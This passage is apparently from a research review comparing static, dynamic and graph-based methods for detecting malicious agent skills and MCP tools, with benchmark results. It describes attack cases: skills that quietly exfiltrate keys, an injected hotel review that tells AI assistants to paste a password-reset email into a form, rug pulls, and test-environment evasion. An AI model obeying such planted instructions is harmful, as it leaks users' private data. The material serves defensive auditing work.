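People checked very little of this. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, examined 150 deviations and judged whether the recorded evidence supported the capability claim. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported the claim in between 87.7% and 97.5% of those. Two language models from outside the pipeline reviewed a separate sample and upheld fewer of the capability claims, 74% and 49%. Nobody checked the intent labels against human judgements, so the split between oversight and intent is a model's estimate. A later section discusses how such labels should be checked.

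### Using BIV to detect malicious skills

A deviation alone doesn't show that a skill is malicious, so Wu and colleagues built a separate detector on top of BIV. An LLM judge reads the skill together with BIV's evidence and labels it safe or malicious. If BIV rates the structural evidence as high risk or worse, the detector marks the skill as malicious regardless of the judge's label.

Wu and colleagues tested the detector on 906 skills, 404 malicious and 502 harmless. Only 44 of the malicious skills came from real attacks. They generated the other 360 with published methods for planting attacks in skills. They compared the detector with two baselines. The rule-based baseline was only the behavioural component of Cisco's Skill Scanner. The other was a single request to Claude Opus 4.6, the model BIV used as its judge, to audit the raw skill.

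| Method | Recall, real attacks | F1, real attacks | Recall, all | False-positive rate, all | F1, all |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Rule-based baseline | 39% | 0.26 | 35% | 18.1% | 0.44 |
| Single model request | 32% | 0.47 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| BIV detector | 64% | 0.68 | 93% | 2.2% | 0.95 |

The unrounded F1 on the whole set is 0.949, but the generated attacks account for most of that result. The detector found 28 of the 44 real attacks, still twice as many as the single request found, although the sample is small. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the detector found 38 of the 44.

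The result supports giving a model structured evidence. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from comparing purpose with behaviour, because BIV's detector also used the chains and the override. In one real presentation-editing skill, the judge accepted code that gave an outsider control of the machine as necessary for the skill's stated purpose, and only the override marked the skill as malicious.

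### Following data from instructions into code

BIV reads instructions and code separately and puts the results into one set. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that connects instructions and code more closely. The Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS) treats the written instructions as part of the program.

The main example is a skill for editing presentations. One step of its instructions packs the finished file, and the next requires the agent to run a "backup" script, which sends the file to a fixed outside server. The instructions alone make this look like a routine backup. The script shows the upload, but many legitimate programs upload files, and only the instructions show that this file is the user's finished presentation. The server's name includes the name of SkillJect, a research method for generating skill attacks, so the sample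 may be a demonstration rather than a criminal's work.

SCS analyses a skill in four stages:

1. It splits SKILL.md into steps, and a language model translates each step into calls to a small set of functions, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data. "Read the SSH key and upload it" becomes one call that stores the key in a variable and another that sends the variable. Advice about formatting a summary produces no call.
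2. Automatic checks reject calls that are malformed or use functions outside the set. SCS also restores links between steps where the model has lost them.
3. SCS analyses the bundled Python, JavaScript and shell scripts in a similar way, then joins them to the translated instructions in one graph. An edge in the graph shows, for instance, that a file from step 5 goes into the script that step 6 runs.
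4. It passes security labels along the graph and applies fixed rules to the result.

Each value v in the graph carries three labels, ⟨T(v), S(v), C(v)⟩. T runs from 0 for a fully trusted source to 3 for an untrusted one, and S runs from 0 for public data to 4 for secrets. C is the set of operations that produced the value, such as reading a file or decoding hidden text. When two values combine, the result takes the higher T, the higher S and every operation from both sets:

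⟨max(T₁, T₂), max(S₁, S₂), C₁ ∪ C₂⟩

If a script puts a city name with S = 0 and an access key with S = 4 into one message, the message has S = 4. SCS repeats the calculation until no label changes. One rule then reports possible data theft whenever a value with S of at least 3 goes into an outbound network request. Most rules need no model, but a language model decides whether text that seems to override the agent's safety rules is a real instruction or only a quotation or a warning.

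The translation depends on a model, so Zhao and colleagues tested it separately. Two annotators labelled 400 instruction steps, each from a different skill, with the calls and links a correct translation would need. The five models they tried translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly in every respect. That is a good result for single steps, but the model has more chances to make a mistake when an attack depends on several steps.

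The main test used 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, all verified by hand. It compared SCS with seven other tools, and each tool that uses a language model was run with the same five models. The figures below are averages over those models. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because half of the skills were harmless.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
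| - | - | - | - | - |
| SCS | 95.2% | 80.2% | 86.9% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.3% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 18% |
| MalSkills | 93.7% | 61.8% | 74.2% | 60% |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 89.7% | 62.8% | 73.8% | 53% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 88.2% | 63.3% | 73.6% | 51% |
| SkillFortify (no model) | 91.5% | 57.2% | 70.4% | 68% |
| SkillLeakBench (no model) | 47.0% | 74.3% | 57.6% | 16% |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench audit | 36.1% | 66.3% | 46.6% | 19% |

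SCS had the best recall and F1, but it flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. Its lead over AI-Infra-Guard depends on the language model used. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two were almost level, at 89.0% and 88.7% F1. With a smaller open model, SCS scored 86.2% and AI-Infra-Guard 67.0%. Fixed rules therefore seem to help most when the language model is weak.

Two methods in the table also appear in the BIV test. The single model request in that test followed the MaliciousAgentSkillsBench audit, and it found about a third of the real attacks in both studies. The studies drew partly on the same collection of skills. Cisco's scanner found 39% of the real attacks when Wu and colleagues ran only its behavioural component, but about 90% in this test, where it also used a language model.

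Zhao and colleagues also ran SCS on 66,157 skills from a ClawHub snapshot of 20 April 2026, and it flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, 88% of them from two publishers. About 25% of the flags were therefore correct, compared with 80% on the balanced test set, mainly because malicious skills are much rarer on a real marketplace.

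The 627 confirmed cases are just under 1% of the snapshot, whereas BIV's classifier predicted that 8.8% of the skills in its own snapshot were malicious. The snapshots have different dates, and SCS must have missed some attacks, but the gap is still a strong reason to treat the skills BIV flagged as candidates for review rather than count them all as malicious.

### Tool descriptions and server code

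For MCP servers, the equivalent check compares a tool's description with the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiFF. The program groups each server's functions into chains of calls, and a language model summarises both the chains and the documentation. MCPDiFF then calculates how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. Coverage was complete for 5,303 servers, between 80% and 100% for 3,544, and below 80% for the remaining 1,393, or about 13%.

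Undocumented functions let one development framework terminate any process on the machine and let a finance server place and cancel real trades. Another server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, but its code could change user information. MCPDiFF ignores features that the author advertised but never built, because Li and colleagues did not consider them a security threat.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as inconsistent if its claimed function differs from its actual function, or if running it has effects that the description leaves out. The paper describes seven types of mismatch, all of which occur in real servers.

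| Type | Real example |
| - | - |
| Overclaimed function | A trading tool advertised a step for user approval but submitted orders without it |
| Undeclared function | A tool for echoing messages also returned a secret key |
| Misclaimed function | A weather tool looked up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | A tool to "process some data" only put two values into a fixed sentence |
| Undeclared resource use | A tool for extracting text left extra files on the disk |
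| Undeclared change | A tool for saving code also changed the file's permissions |
| Undeclared data leak | A "local" PDF converter uploaded the PDF to an outside service |

The program DCIChecker collects a tool's code and asks a language model two questions: whether the description and code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it makes a third request to decide. In a hand-checked sample of 400 tools, the first question alone found 47% of the mismatches, while the second found all of them but raised many more false alarms. The full procedure reached 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall.

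That recall is probably too high for servers in general. Half of the sample came from tools that DCIChecker had flagged as inconsistent, although these were only about a ninth of all the tools it checked. In the other half, it had missed five mismatches among 200 tools. If it missed the same share of all the tools it didn't flag, its recall would be about 83%, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

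Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. A further 2,170 tools had no description. Overclaimed functions were the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4%, and undeclared effects such as changes and data leaks made up 24.8%.

Existing scanners each missed more than half of these problems. Of the 197 real mismatches in the hand-checked sample, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCPDiFF, which Shi and colleagues had to rebuild from its description, flagged 90. Two general code scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged 34 and 5. Only MCPDiFF was designed to find mismatches, so the other tools' low counts show a gap in coverage more than a failure.

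The rates of 9.93%, 13%, 35% and 80% measure different things. Shi and colleagues counted tools and then servers, Li and colleagues counted servers below a threshold, and BIV counted any skill with at least one mismatched capability.

### Does a mismatch show malice?

All three research groups accept that most mismatches can be explained without an attacker. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, copy a template with permissions they don't need, or advertise a feature they never finish. Shi and colleagues found that mismatches cluster on particular servers and that tools on the same server tend to share a type of mismatch, which fits developers' habits better than deliberate attacks.

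A mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour is weak evidence of malice on its own. Suppose 1% of skills are malicious and all of those have a mismatch, but so do 80% of skills overall. Then 1.25% of the skills with a mismatch would be malicious, barely more than the 1% among all skills. An audit that blocked every skill with a mismatch would block most of the marketplace.

Wu and colleagues reply that the type of deviation matters more than its presence. They would send the 5.0% of skills that carry multi-stage attack chains to a mandatory security review, give another 16.8% a lighter review, and ask developers to correct the documentation of a further 57.9%. This division is sensible, even if the intent labels behind it need checking. However, a combination of capabilities is not always suspicious either. File-to-file pipelines have their own compound flag, but the classifier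 labelled only 8% of them adversarial.

Shi and colleagues instead reply that a mismatch can do harm without malice. If a user asks an agent to keep a confidential document on the machine, the agent may trust the description of the "local" PDF converter and upload the document anyway, whether the developer was dishonest or careless. This is a strong reason to report mismatches, but as defects to correct rather than as evidence of an attack.

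A vague description can hide a mismatch. One that says "manages your files and accounts" arguably declares almost everything, so whatever the package actually does will fit within it. Honest authors who write specific descriptions would then face more alarms than vague ones. BIV's quotation filter offers some protection because a model must point to words that support each declared capability, but a broad phrase can support several. Shi and colleagues treat an ambiguous description as a type of mismatch in its own right. This type was the hardest to detect, with DCIChecker finding 26 of 40 cases in a constructed test set, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other type. CHABADA's comparison with similar apps suggests another response. A file manager that reads cloud credentials would be unusual among file managers however loosely its author described it, although an attacker can still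 choose which group to resemble.

Shi and colleagues also propose that standards bodies add structured fields for a tool's side effects. Tool authors would have to state, for instance, whether a tool sends data out, and a blank or false answer would be easier to check than a loosely worded description.

The hardest case is a package that openly declares dangerous behaviour. The weather skill that admits to reading a cloud access key passes the comparison but is still dangerous. Pandita and colleagues faced the same problem in 2013. They conceded that a developer can lie in a description, and they did not try to detect lies. They argued instead that a strange claim would look out of place to a person reading it before installation, and that false claims could justify removing the app from the market. The second argument still holds for skills, but the first is weaker now because the reader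 is often a language model that treats the description as guidance for its work. Unit 42 also concedes that BIV is not robust against an attacker who has studied the method and writes descriptions to mislead the model.

Checks that ignore the declaration can catch some of these cases. SCS's rules ignore the stated purpose, so they would flag a secret going to an unknown server even if the package's author had announced it. BIV's override also responds to certain chains in the code, declared or not. But a legitimate backup or deployment tool may have to send sensitive data out, and rules that ignore its purpose will sometimes flag it. This may explain part of SCS's 24% false-positive rate. A reviewer then has to decide whether the task needs the data and whether the destination belongs to the service the user chose. Except for the final review in the SCS study, none of these methods involves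 running the package, so they can also miss behaviour that appears only at run time.

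## What does running a package show that reading it cannot?

The skill oura-briefing includes a script that, according to its documentation, deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. A language model that read the package accepted this claim and rated the skill as normal. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran the script without confirming anything, and the script deleted the files anyway. The code had no confirmation check, so a more careful reader could have found the problem. But a reader can guess wrongly about what a script will do, and running this one showed its behavior directly.

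Malware scanners have long run suspicious programs in a sandbox. A skill is harder to test this way because its written instructions have no effect until an agent reads them, so the result depends partly on what that agent does.

### The steps of a test run

Suppose an auditor tests the weather skill from the previous section, which reads the user's cloud access key without disclosing it.

1. The auditor installs the skill in a container, an isolated environment that is easy to delete afterwards, and puts a fake cloud key where a real one would normally be.
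2. The auditor gives an agent a request that fits the advertised purpose, such as tomorrow's forecast for Oslo.
3. Monitoring software records which files the agent and its scripts open or change, which programs they start and which network connections they make.
4. The auditor compares this record with the purpose. The skill has to contact a weather service, but it has no reason to open the cloud key, and sending the key anywhere would be strong evidence of theft.

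The container has to be safe but also realistic. When Zhao and colleagues ran the skills their scanner had flagged, they used synthetic files and non-working credentials. If a skill needs an outside account, the run may fail, which can look like good behaviour. To address this, *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) supplies stand-ins for some services, including a mock Gmail command that records what the skill tries to do with it. When a run breaks down for another reason, a language model diagnoses the fault and tries again.

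Running a package reveals hidden behaviour only if the task and test files trigger it. Lan and Xiao give the example of a file organiser with a hidden rule that selects certain files and sends them out for "review". The rule does little harm in an empty folder, so the test folder has to contain something worth stealing, such as a file of login details. Their method has a model list the tools and data the skill could reach, then writes plausible user requests that would exercise them. On 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, it found 44 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged four harmless ones.

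Running a package reveals very little unless the tests are based on reading it first. SkillSentry reads a package and designs each test around something suspicious in it. With this guidance, it found 96% and 95% of the malicious skills in two benchmarks. When Li and colleagues removed the guidance and relied on execution alone, it found 8% and 4%. The two lower figures appear to come from samples of only about 25 malicious skills per benchmark, so they are rough, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

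The last step, judging the record, takes more than a list of forbidden events. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills in a sandbox, and 762 triggered at least one warning sign. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed only 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools that do sensitive things by design, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

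### Separating the skill's actions from the agent's

A record can show that something happened without showing that the skill caused it. An agent asked to tidy up a project might delete files whether or not it has a skill installed. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires controlled, repeated trials for any claim about a skill's effect.

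SkillSentry builds a control into every test by running the same task four times. Two runs use an ordinary environment, one with the skill and one without it. The other two use an environment with an added decoy, such as a password that the task doesn't need. SkillSentry discards any effect that also occurs without the skill. It reports the skill as unsafe only if the remaining action was completed, the package's contents explain it and the advertised task doesn't require it. Opening the decoy alone is not enough. If a run never reaches the behaviour under test, the verdict is "unresolved" rather than safe.

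These checks reduce false alarms. The full method wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless skills on average. This rose to 10% without the control runs, and to 34% when SkillSentry no longer required evidence that an action had been completed, though these comparisons also seem to use small samples. The method uses a lot of time and computation, taking two minutes and about 188,000 input tokens per skill on one benchmark.

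### SkillDetonate

SkillDetonate, which Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Cloak and Detonate*, runs a skill with an ordinary coding agent and monitors system calls. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or send data. SkillDetonate applies two rules to them:

- Data from sensitive files must not go to a network address outside an approved list.
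- The skill must not cause writes outside approved folders, or install or run programs from untrusted sources.

To apply the first rule, SkillDetonate has to follow data through the agent's language model, where a system-call monitor can't track it. It does this by giving the agent unique markers in place of real secrets. When the agent opens a file of SSH keys, for example, it receives a marker such as "#data7". If the agent later writes a command containing "#data7", SkillDetonate can trace that value back to the key file. Outside the model, it treats every file that a program writes after reading marked data as marked too, so it can still track the data after compression or encryption. It also passes any new instruction files that the skill creates during the run back to the agent, so the test covers instructions that were not in the original package.

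Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 generated malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, and on 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*. The table compares its results on skills in their original form with those of Cisco's Skill Scanner and an agent that was simply asked whether each skill was malicious.

| | SkillDetonate | Skill Scanner (Cisco) | Agent asked to judge |
| - | - | - | - |
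| Recall, generated attacks | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Recall, real attacks | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Average time per skill | 153 s | 21 s | 38 s |
| Average tokens per skill | 14,100 | 5,600 | 2,600 |

The time and token figures are averages over the whole evaluation, which also included altered versions of the skills. Ji and colleagues made these because they had found that more than 90% of known malicious skills could pass each of eight scanners after being altered in ways that kept the harmful behaviour. With two kinds of altered skill included, SkillDetonate's recall was 96.7% on the generated attacks and 87.3% on the real ones, and its false-positive rate was still 2%. Adding another set, altered with a different research group's method, lowered average recall on the generated attacks to 94.8%.

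On real attacks in their original form, Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate and took about a seventh of the time. Most of these malicious skills contain an instruction to install a fake prerequisite, which a scanner can detect whether or not an agent would follow it. SkillDetonate can detect the attack only if the agent acts on the instruction. In most of the cases it missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Other attacks did nothing because the attacker's server was offline or the test lacked an account they needed, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

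Ji and colleagues left out 81 of the real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* because they couldn't reproduce the harmful effect in their Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, recall on real attacks would fall from 87.6% to about 78%. The sample is also repetitive, because at least 488 of the remaining 622 skills must come from the two accounts that published most of *MalSkillBench*'s real attacks.

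Like SCS's rules, SkillDetonate's two rules ignore a skill's stated purpose. A deployment skill that sends a cloud key to the user's cloud provider would therefore break the first rule unless that provider was on the approved list. The 2% false-positive rate comes from only 50 harmless skills in three versions each, a small sample for predicting how often such false alarms would occur on a marketplace.

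### Static, dynamic and agentic evidence combined

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) combine reading and running in three layers. The first layer checks a skill's files against 58,674 general rules for malware and backdoors. It forwards each match with a severity grade but does not make a decision.

The second layer gives the skill to Claude Opus 4.8 in a container for up to 300 seconds. Claude tries the skill's normal functions on dummy data, but is told to skip anything harmful and write down what it skipped and why. Software records system calls, network traffic and changes to files during the run. The layer then calculates a risk score from any suspicious patterns. Each pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points depending on its severity, and a multiplier adjusts this for the quality of the evidence. The strongest pattern counts in full and the others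 count at a tenth of their value. The layer adds a bonus of up to 15 points when independent evidence agrees.

For example, a 70-point pattern that appears in the skill's files but never runs might get a multiplier of 0.70, which leaves 49 points. A 40-point pattern that did run would add 4. The total of 53 is above the threshold of 35 for a malicious result. Truong-Le and colleagues call the score a heuristic, and they didn't test how much the results depend on these weights.

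In the third, "agentic" layer, several language models examine the skill and the evidence from the other two layers. One model plans the investigation, others carry it out, and another gives the verdict. If the evidence is still unclear after three rounds, the case goes to a person, though this didn't happen with any of the test cases.

Truong-Le and colleagues tested the pipeline on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, kept separate from the 560 they used for development. They compared it with two general tools and two configurations of Cisco's scanner. They also varied the evidence given to the third layer to measure what each of the other layers contributed.

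| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
| - | - | - | - |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 33% | 28% | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 91% | 82% | 0.72 |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 91% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Skill Scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% | 0.72 |
| Third layer, skill's contents only | 68% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Third layer with static evidence | 35% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Third layer with dynamic evidence | 79% | 8% | 0.85 |
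| Full pipeline | 85% | 8% | 0.89 |

The general malware rules were a poor guide to intent, since harmless skills set off 106 YARA alerts on average and malicious ones only 60. When the third layer received these static findings without any dynamic evidence from a run, it raised 3 false alarms instead of 21, but its recall was almost halved. Dynamic evidence improved results the most. Adding static evidence to the dynamic evidence caught another five malicious skills and raised no new false alarms.

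Some of the gain from dynamic evidence may come from Claude Opus 4.8 reading the skill rather than from running it. Claude reads the skill before trying it, and its notes on what it refused to do become part of the evidence. The third layer uses smaller Qwen models, so it benefits from a stronger model's reading as well as from the recorded events. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. Testing a version in which Claude reads the skill but runs nothing would show the difference.

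The comparison with Cisco's scanner has a similar problem, because the scanner used a language model with 8 billion parameters and the pipeline's main model had 122 billion. The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because many of the skills counted as harmless came from a curated public list and nobody had checked them independently.

Evidence from a run can also fail to prevent a false alarm. The pipeline classified a harmless skill called research-lookup as malicious because the skill used an access key for an outside service and included instructions to install a program with a command that downloads and runs a script. The skill scored 27.5 in the run, below the threshold, but the third layer still gave it a final score of 92.

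### Attacks that leave no system event

Some instruction-only attacks change only what the agent writes. Truong-Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which malicious skills led coding agents to recommend software packages the attacker chose during otherwise normal programming tasks. In a test run, such an attack produces an ordinary answer with a bad recommendation. The agent opens no secret file and contacts no strange server, so neither of SkillDetonate's rules would apply.

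An auditor can also record the conversation, as Lan and Xiao do, but must then decide whether a recommendation is biased or just one of several reasonable choices. Control runs without the skill could help. If an agent recommends the same obscure package in most runs with the skill and never without it, the skill is probably responsible. SkillSentry makes this comparison for actions and changes to the system, but not for the agent's advice.

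There is also no harmful event to observe when the agent refuses to run a script. Lan and Xiao tested a skill called report-brief-sync, which was supposed to tidy up reports. The agent read its script, saw that it would send the agent's login details to an outside server and declined to run it. Lan and Xiao label such cases "harmful blocked" and count the skill as malicious. This is sensible, because a less careful agent would not protect its user in this way. But the evidence came from the agent reading the script, so this was a static finding made during a dynamic test.

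### Behaviour that depends on circumstances

A run shows only what a package did on one day, on one machine and for one task. A skill might wait until a certain date, act only in one country or react only to requests about invoices. It might also behave differently when it detects a test environment, and Ji and colleagues accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden condition. Auditors can change the clock, the apparent location and the task, but they can't try every combination. SkillSentry looks for conditions in the code and sets up runs that meet them, which works only if the conditions are visible in the code.

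Remote MCP servers are harder to audit by execution, because a container can record only what the agent sends to the server and what comes back. All the measured results in this section are for skills, so they provide little evidence of how well execution would work on remote servers.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent may follow a harmful instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, even under identical conditions. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once and acknowledge that their results don't show how much a second run would differ.

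The effect of repetition is easy to calculate. If harm appears with probability p in any one run, a run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of harm per run | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs needed for a miss rate of 5% or less |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
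| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Running a skill ten times will usually reveal behaviour that appears in about a third of runs, but will probably miss rare behaviour. Rare behaviour may be enough for an attacker, since a skill that steals a key in 1% of sessions will still steal many keys if thousands of people use it.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of showing the harm. If a skill does harm only in December, p is zero for every test in June, and a hundred identical runs that month would not reveal it. An auditor who can do only ten runs would probably do better to vary the task and the circumstances than to repeat one test.

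Repeated runs also make it more likely that a harmless skill will be wrongly flagged. If each run wrongly flagged 2% of harmless skills and the errors were independent, ten runs would wrongly flag about 18% of them at least once. Real errors are likely to be less independent, because the same unusual but legitimate action tends to trigger the same rule each time.

Running skills is also slow. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, a single machine would need about 117 days to run each of the 66,157 skills in Zhao and colleagues' ClawHub snapshot once, and more than three years to run each ten times. A marketplace could divide the work among many machines, or run only the skills that a static scan had flagged, as Zhao and colleagues did. The second option takes much less machine time, but the marketplace would never run a malicious skill that passed the static scan.

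## What must be audited beyond the single package?

A tool that reads a user's mail and does only what its description says can pass every check in the previous sections. Whether it is safe to install still depends on the agent, because the tool is a greater risk in an agent that also browses the web and posts messages than in one that can only answer on screen. An auditor therefore also has to examine the other packages on the agent, anything that changes after the check, and the agent program itself.

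### The lethal trifecta

An agent with Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) can leak data even if none of its packages are malicious, because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content.

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that each ability is easy to overlook. Email is untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. An agent can send data out by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. GitHub's official MCP server had all three abilities by itself. It could read public issues, which an attacker could have written. It could also read private code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

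Vendors usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could be stolen. But MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor controls the combination. Willison also distrusts products that promise to filter out these attacks, and considers a 95% success rate a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

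He advises avoiding the combination altogether. That is the safest rule, but it excludes some of the most useful agents. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages, many of them from strangers, and send replies. An auditor of such an agent has to find out exactly how data could leak and whether anything would stop it.

### An audit as a search for paths

An auditor can draw the agent as a graph in which each tool is a node and an edge connects two tools if the output of one can influence the use of the other. In most agents, every result goes into the same context, and the model writes its next tool call from that context, so almost any tool can influence any other. The auditor marks each tool that takes in untrusted text, reads private data or sends data out. A path is dangerous if the agent can take in untrusted text and read private data, in either order, before it sends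 data out. The private data may come first if the user asked about it earlier in the session.

Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes an automated version developed by Invariant Labs, which Snyk had just acquired. This version models the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, including how trustworthy each tool is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the dangerous sequences. The method combines the agent's configuration with data from agents in use. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), calls it a primary technique for examining agents but rates it only "Assess".

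The audit must also cover tools that come with the agent program. When Snyk examined the coding tool Cursor with a connection to Jira, a work-tracking system, it found that Cursor's own terminal was one of the possible ways for data to leave. An audit of the installed packages alone would have missed the terminal.

The marks also have to be right. Snyk's Agent Scan finds the agents, skills and MCP servers on a machine and retrieves the tools' descriptions from the servers. To retrieve them from a local server, it has to start the server, which executes the commands in the server's configuration. Snyk therefore recommends scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox. A description can also be wrong, as the mismatches found by Shi and colleagues show. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents a program that instead uses a server's code to trace data from the agent's request to sensitive operations, and from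 outside content to the answer the agent receives. This is better evidence than a description, but the publisher of a remote server may not share the code.

### Three harmless tools that leak mail

Suppose an agent has tools for reading web pages, searching the user's mail and filling in web forms. The user asks for a summary of a page of hotel reviews. One review contains a request for AI assistants to find the user's latest password-reset message and paste it into a form on another site. The agent reads the page, searches the mail and submits the form.

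Each tool has worked as advertised. BIV, which compares declared and actual capabilities, would find nothing undeclared in any of them, and a test run of each tool alone would look normal. The attacker didn't alter a package or persuade the user to install one.

| Tool | Obvious ability | Ability that is easy to miss |
| - | - | - |
| Web page reader | Takes in untrusted text | Sends data out, because a web address can contain data |
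| Mail search | Reads private data | Takes in untrusted text, because strangers can write to the user |
| Form filler | Sends data out | None in this example |

Removing the form filler might not stop the leak because, as the last column shows, the mail search and the page reader have all three abilities between them. An auditor who considered only the obvious abilities would miss this. A better fix is to restrict how data can leave. The agent could open only addresses the user has supplied, and ask before it submits a form.

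### How combinations grow

An agent with n packages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. With 20 packages, that is 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a 21st package adds another 20 pairs and 190 triples. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, testing every triple once would take about two days for one user's agent. Marking the abilities of 20 packages takes far less work, and a program can then search the graph almost instantly.

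Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, used such marks to survey 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, all packaged to run on the user's machine. A language model first flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then tested tools with fake secrets and confirmed at least one of the three abilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all those surveyed.

| Ability | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
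| - | - | - |
| Takes in untrusted text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

A server-by-server search for the full trifecta would flag only two servers, but there are about 1.9 million ways to pick one server from each of the first three rows. Zhao, Hou and colleagues built ten chains of tools to test whether such combinations leak data, and nine did. The attack worked with five of the seven models and all five agent programs they tried. The tool counts are probably conservative, because only 19 tools were counted as having more than one ability. That seems low if most tools that fetch web pages can also send data in a web address.

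A search for leaks covers only one kind of harm. An agent that takes in untrusted text and can run commands may destroy files without reading anything private or sending anything out. The harm also doesn't have to begin with outside content. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 213 test cases in which several skills are harmful only in combination. These attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across three agent programs and eight models, while evading existing scanners and runtime defences.

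That success rate doesn't apply to attacks in general, because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked once. The user must also install at least two of the attacker's skills, although a publisher could bundle them. The harms the researchers tested include wrong or degraded answers as well as leaks. To find a wrong answer, an auditor would probably have to run the whole set of skills on tasks with known results.

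### Changes after approval

An audit result applies to the content the auditor examined, but the agent may later use different content, such as a linked page that has since been rewritten, an automatic update, or a remote MCP server that its publisher has changed.

In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated that a skill's effect can change after it passes security scans. AIR claimed to have reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that this figure has not been independently confirmed.

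In a "rug pull", a publisher earns trust in a server and then makes it malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems published in March, reports that the protocol had no cryptographic check on the integrity of tool definitions. The agent programs of the time did not alert users when a definition changed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August, with 72,606 version records, and found no tool definitions because the registry's format doesn't include them. Users can therefore check whether a definition has changed since they approved it only if they kept a copy.

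Most changes are probably ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Alerting users to every change would therefore cause frequent, mostly false alarms, and people who see many of those tend to approve changes without reading them. An auditor may also be unable to repeat an earlier test because remote servers disappear. The share that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

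### Pinning, hashes and repeat scans

Version pinning fixes a package at one exact release, such as 1.4.2, so that a new release has no effect until the user chooses it. Adding a hash of the files makes the pin stronger, because an author might replace the contents without changing the version number. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new releases.

A remote server's version number is only a label set by its publisher. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the answers of tools on 16 MCP servers and later sent them the same requests. In every repetition from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that had drifted from the originals, although no server's recorded version had changed. The count of seven excludes three more tools that appeared to drift by the end only because of the test equipment. A different answer is a reason to examine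 the tool again, but it doesn't prove an attack.

An agent program can also store a hash of each tool's description when the user approves it, then ask for approval again if the hash changes. This catches a harmful instruction added to the description later. However, it also prompts the user after harmless edits, such as a corrected comma, and misses changes made only to the code behind the description.

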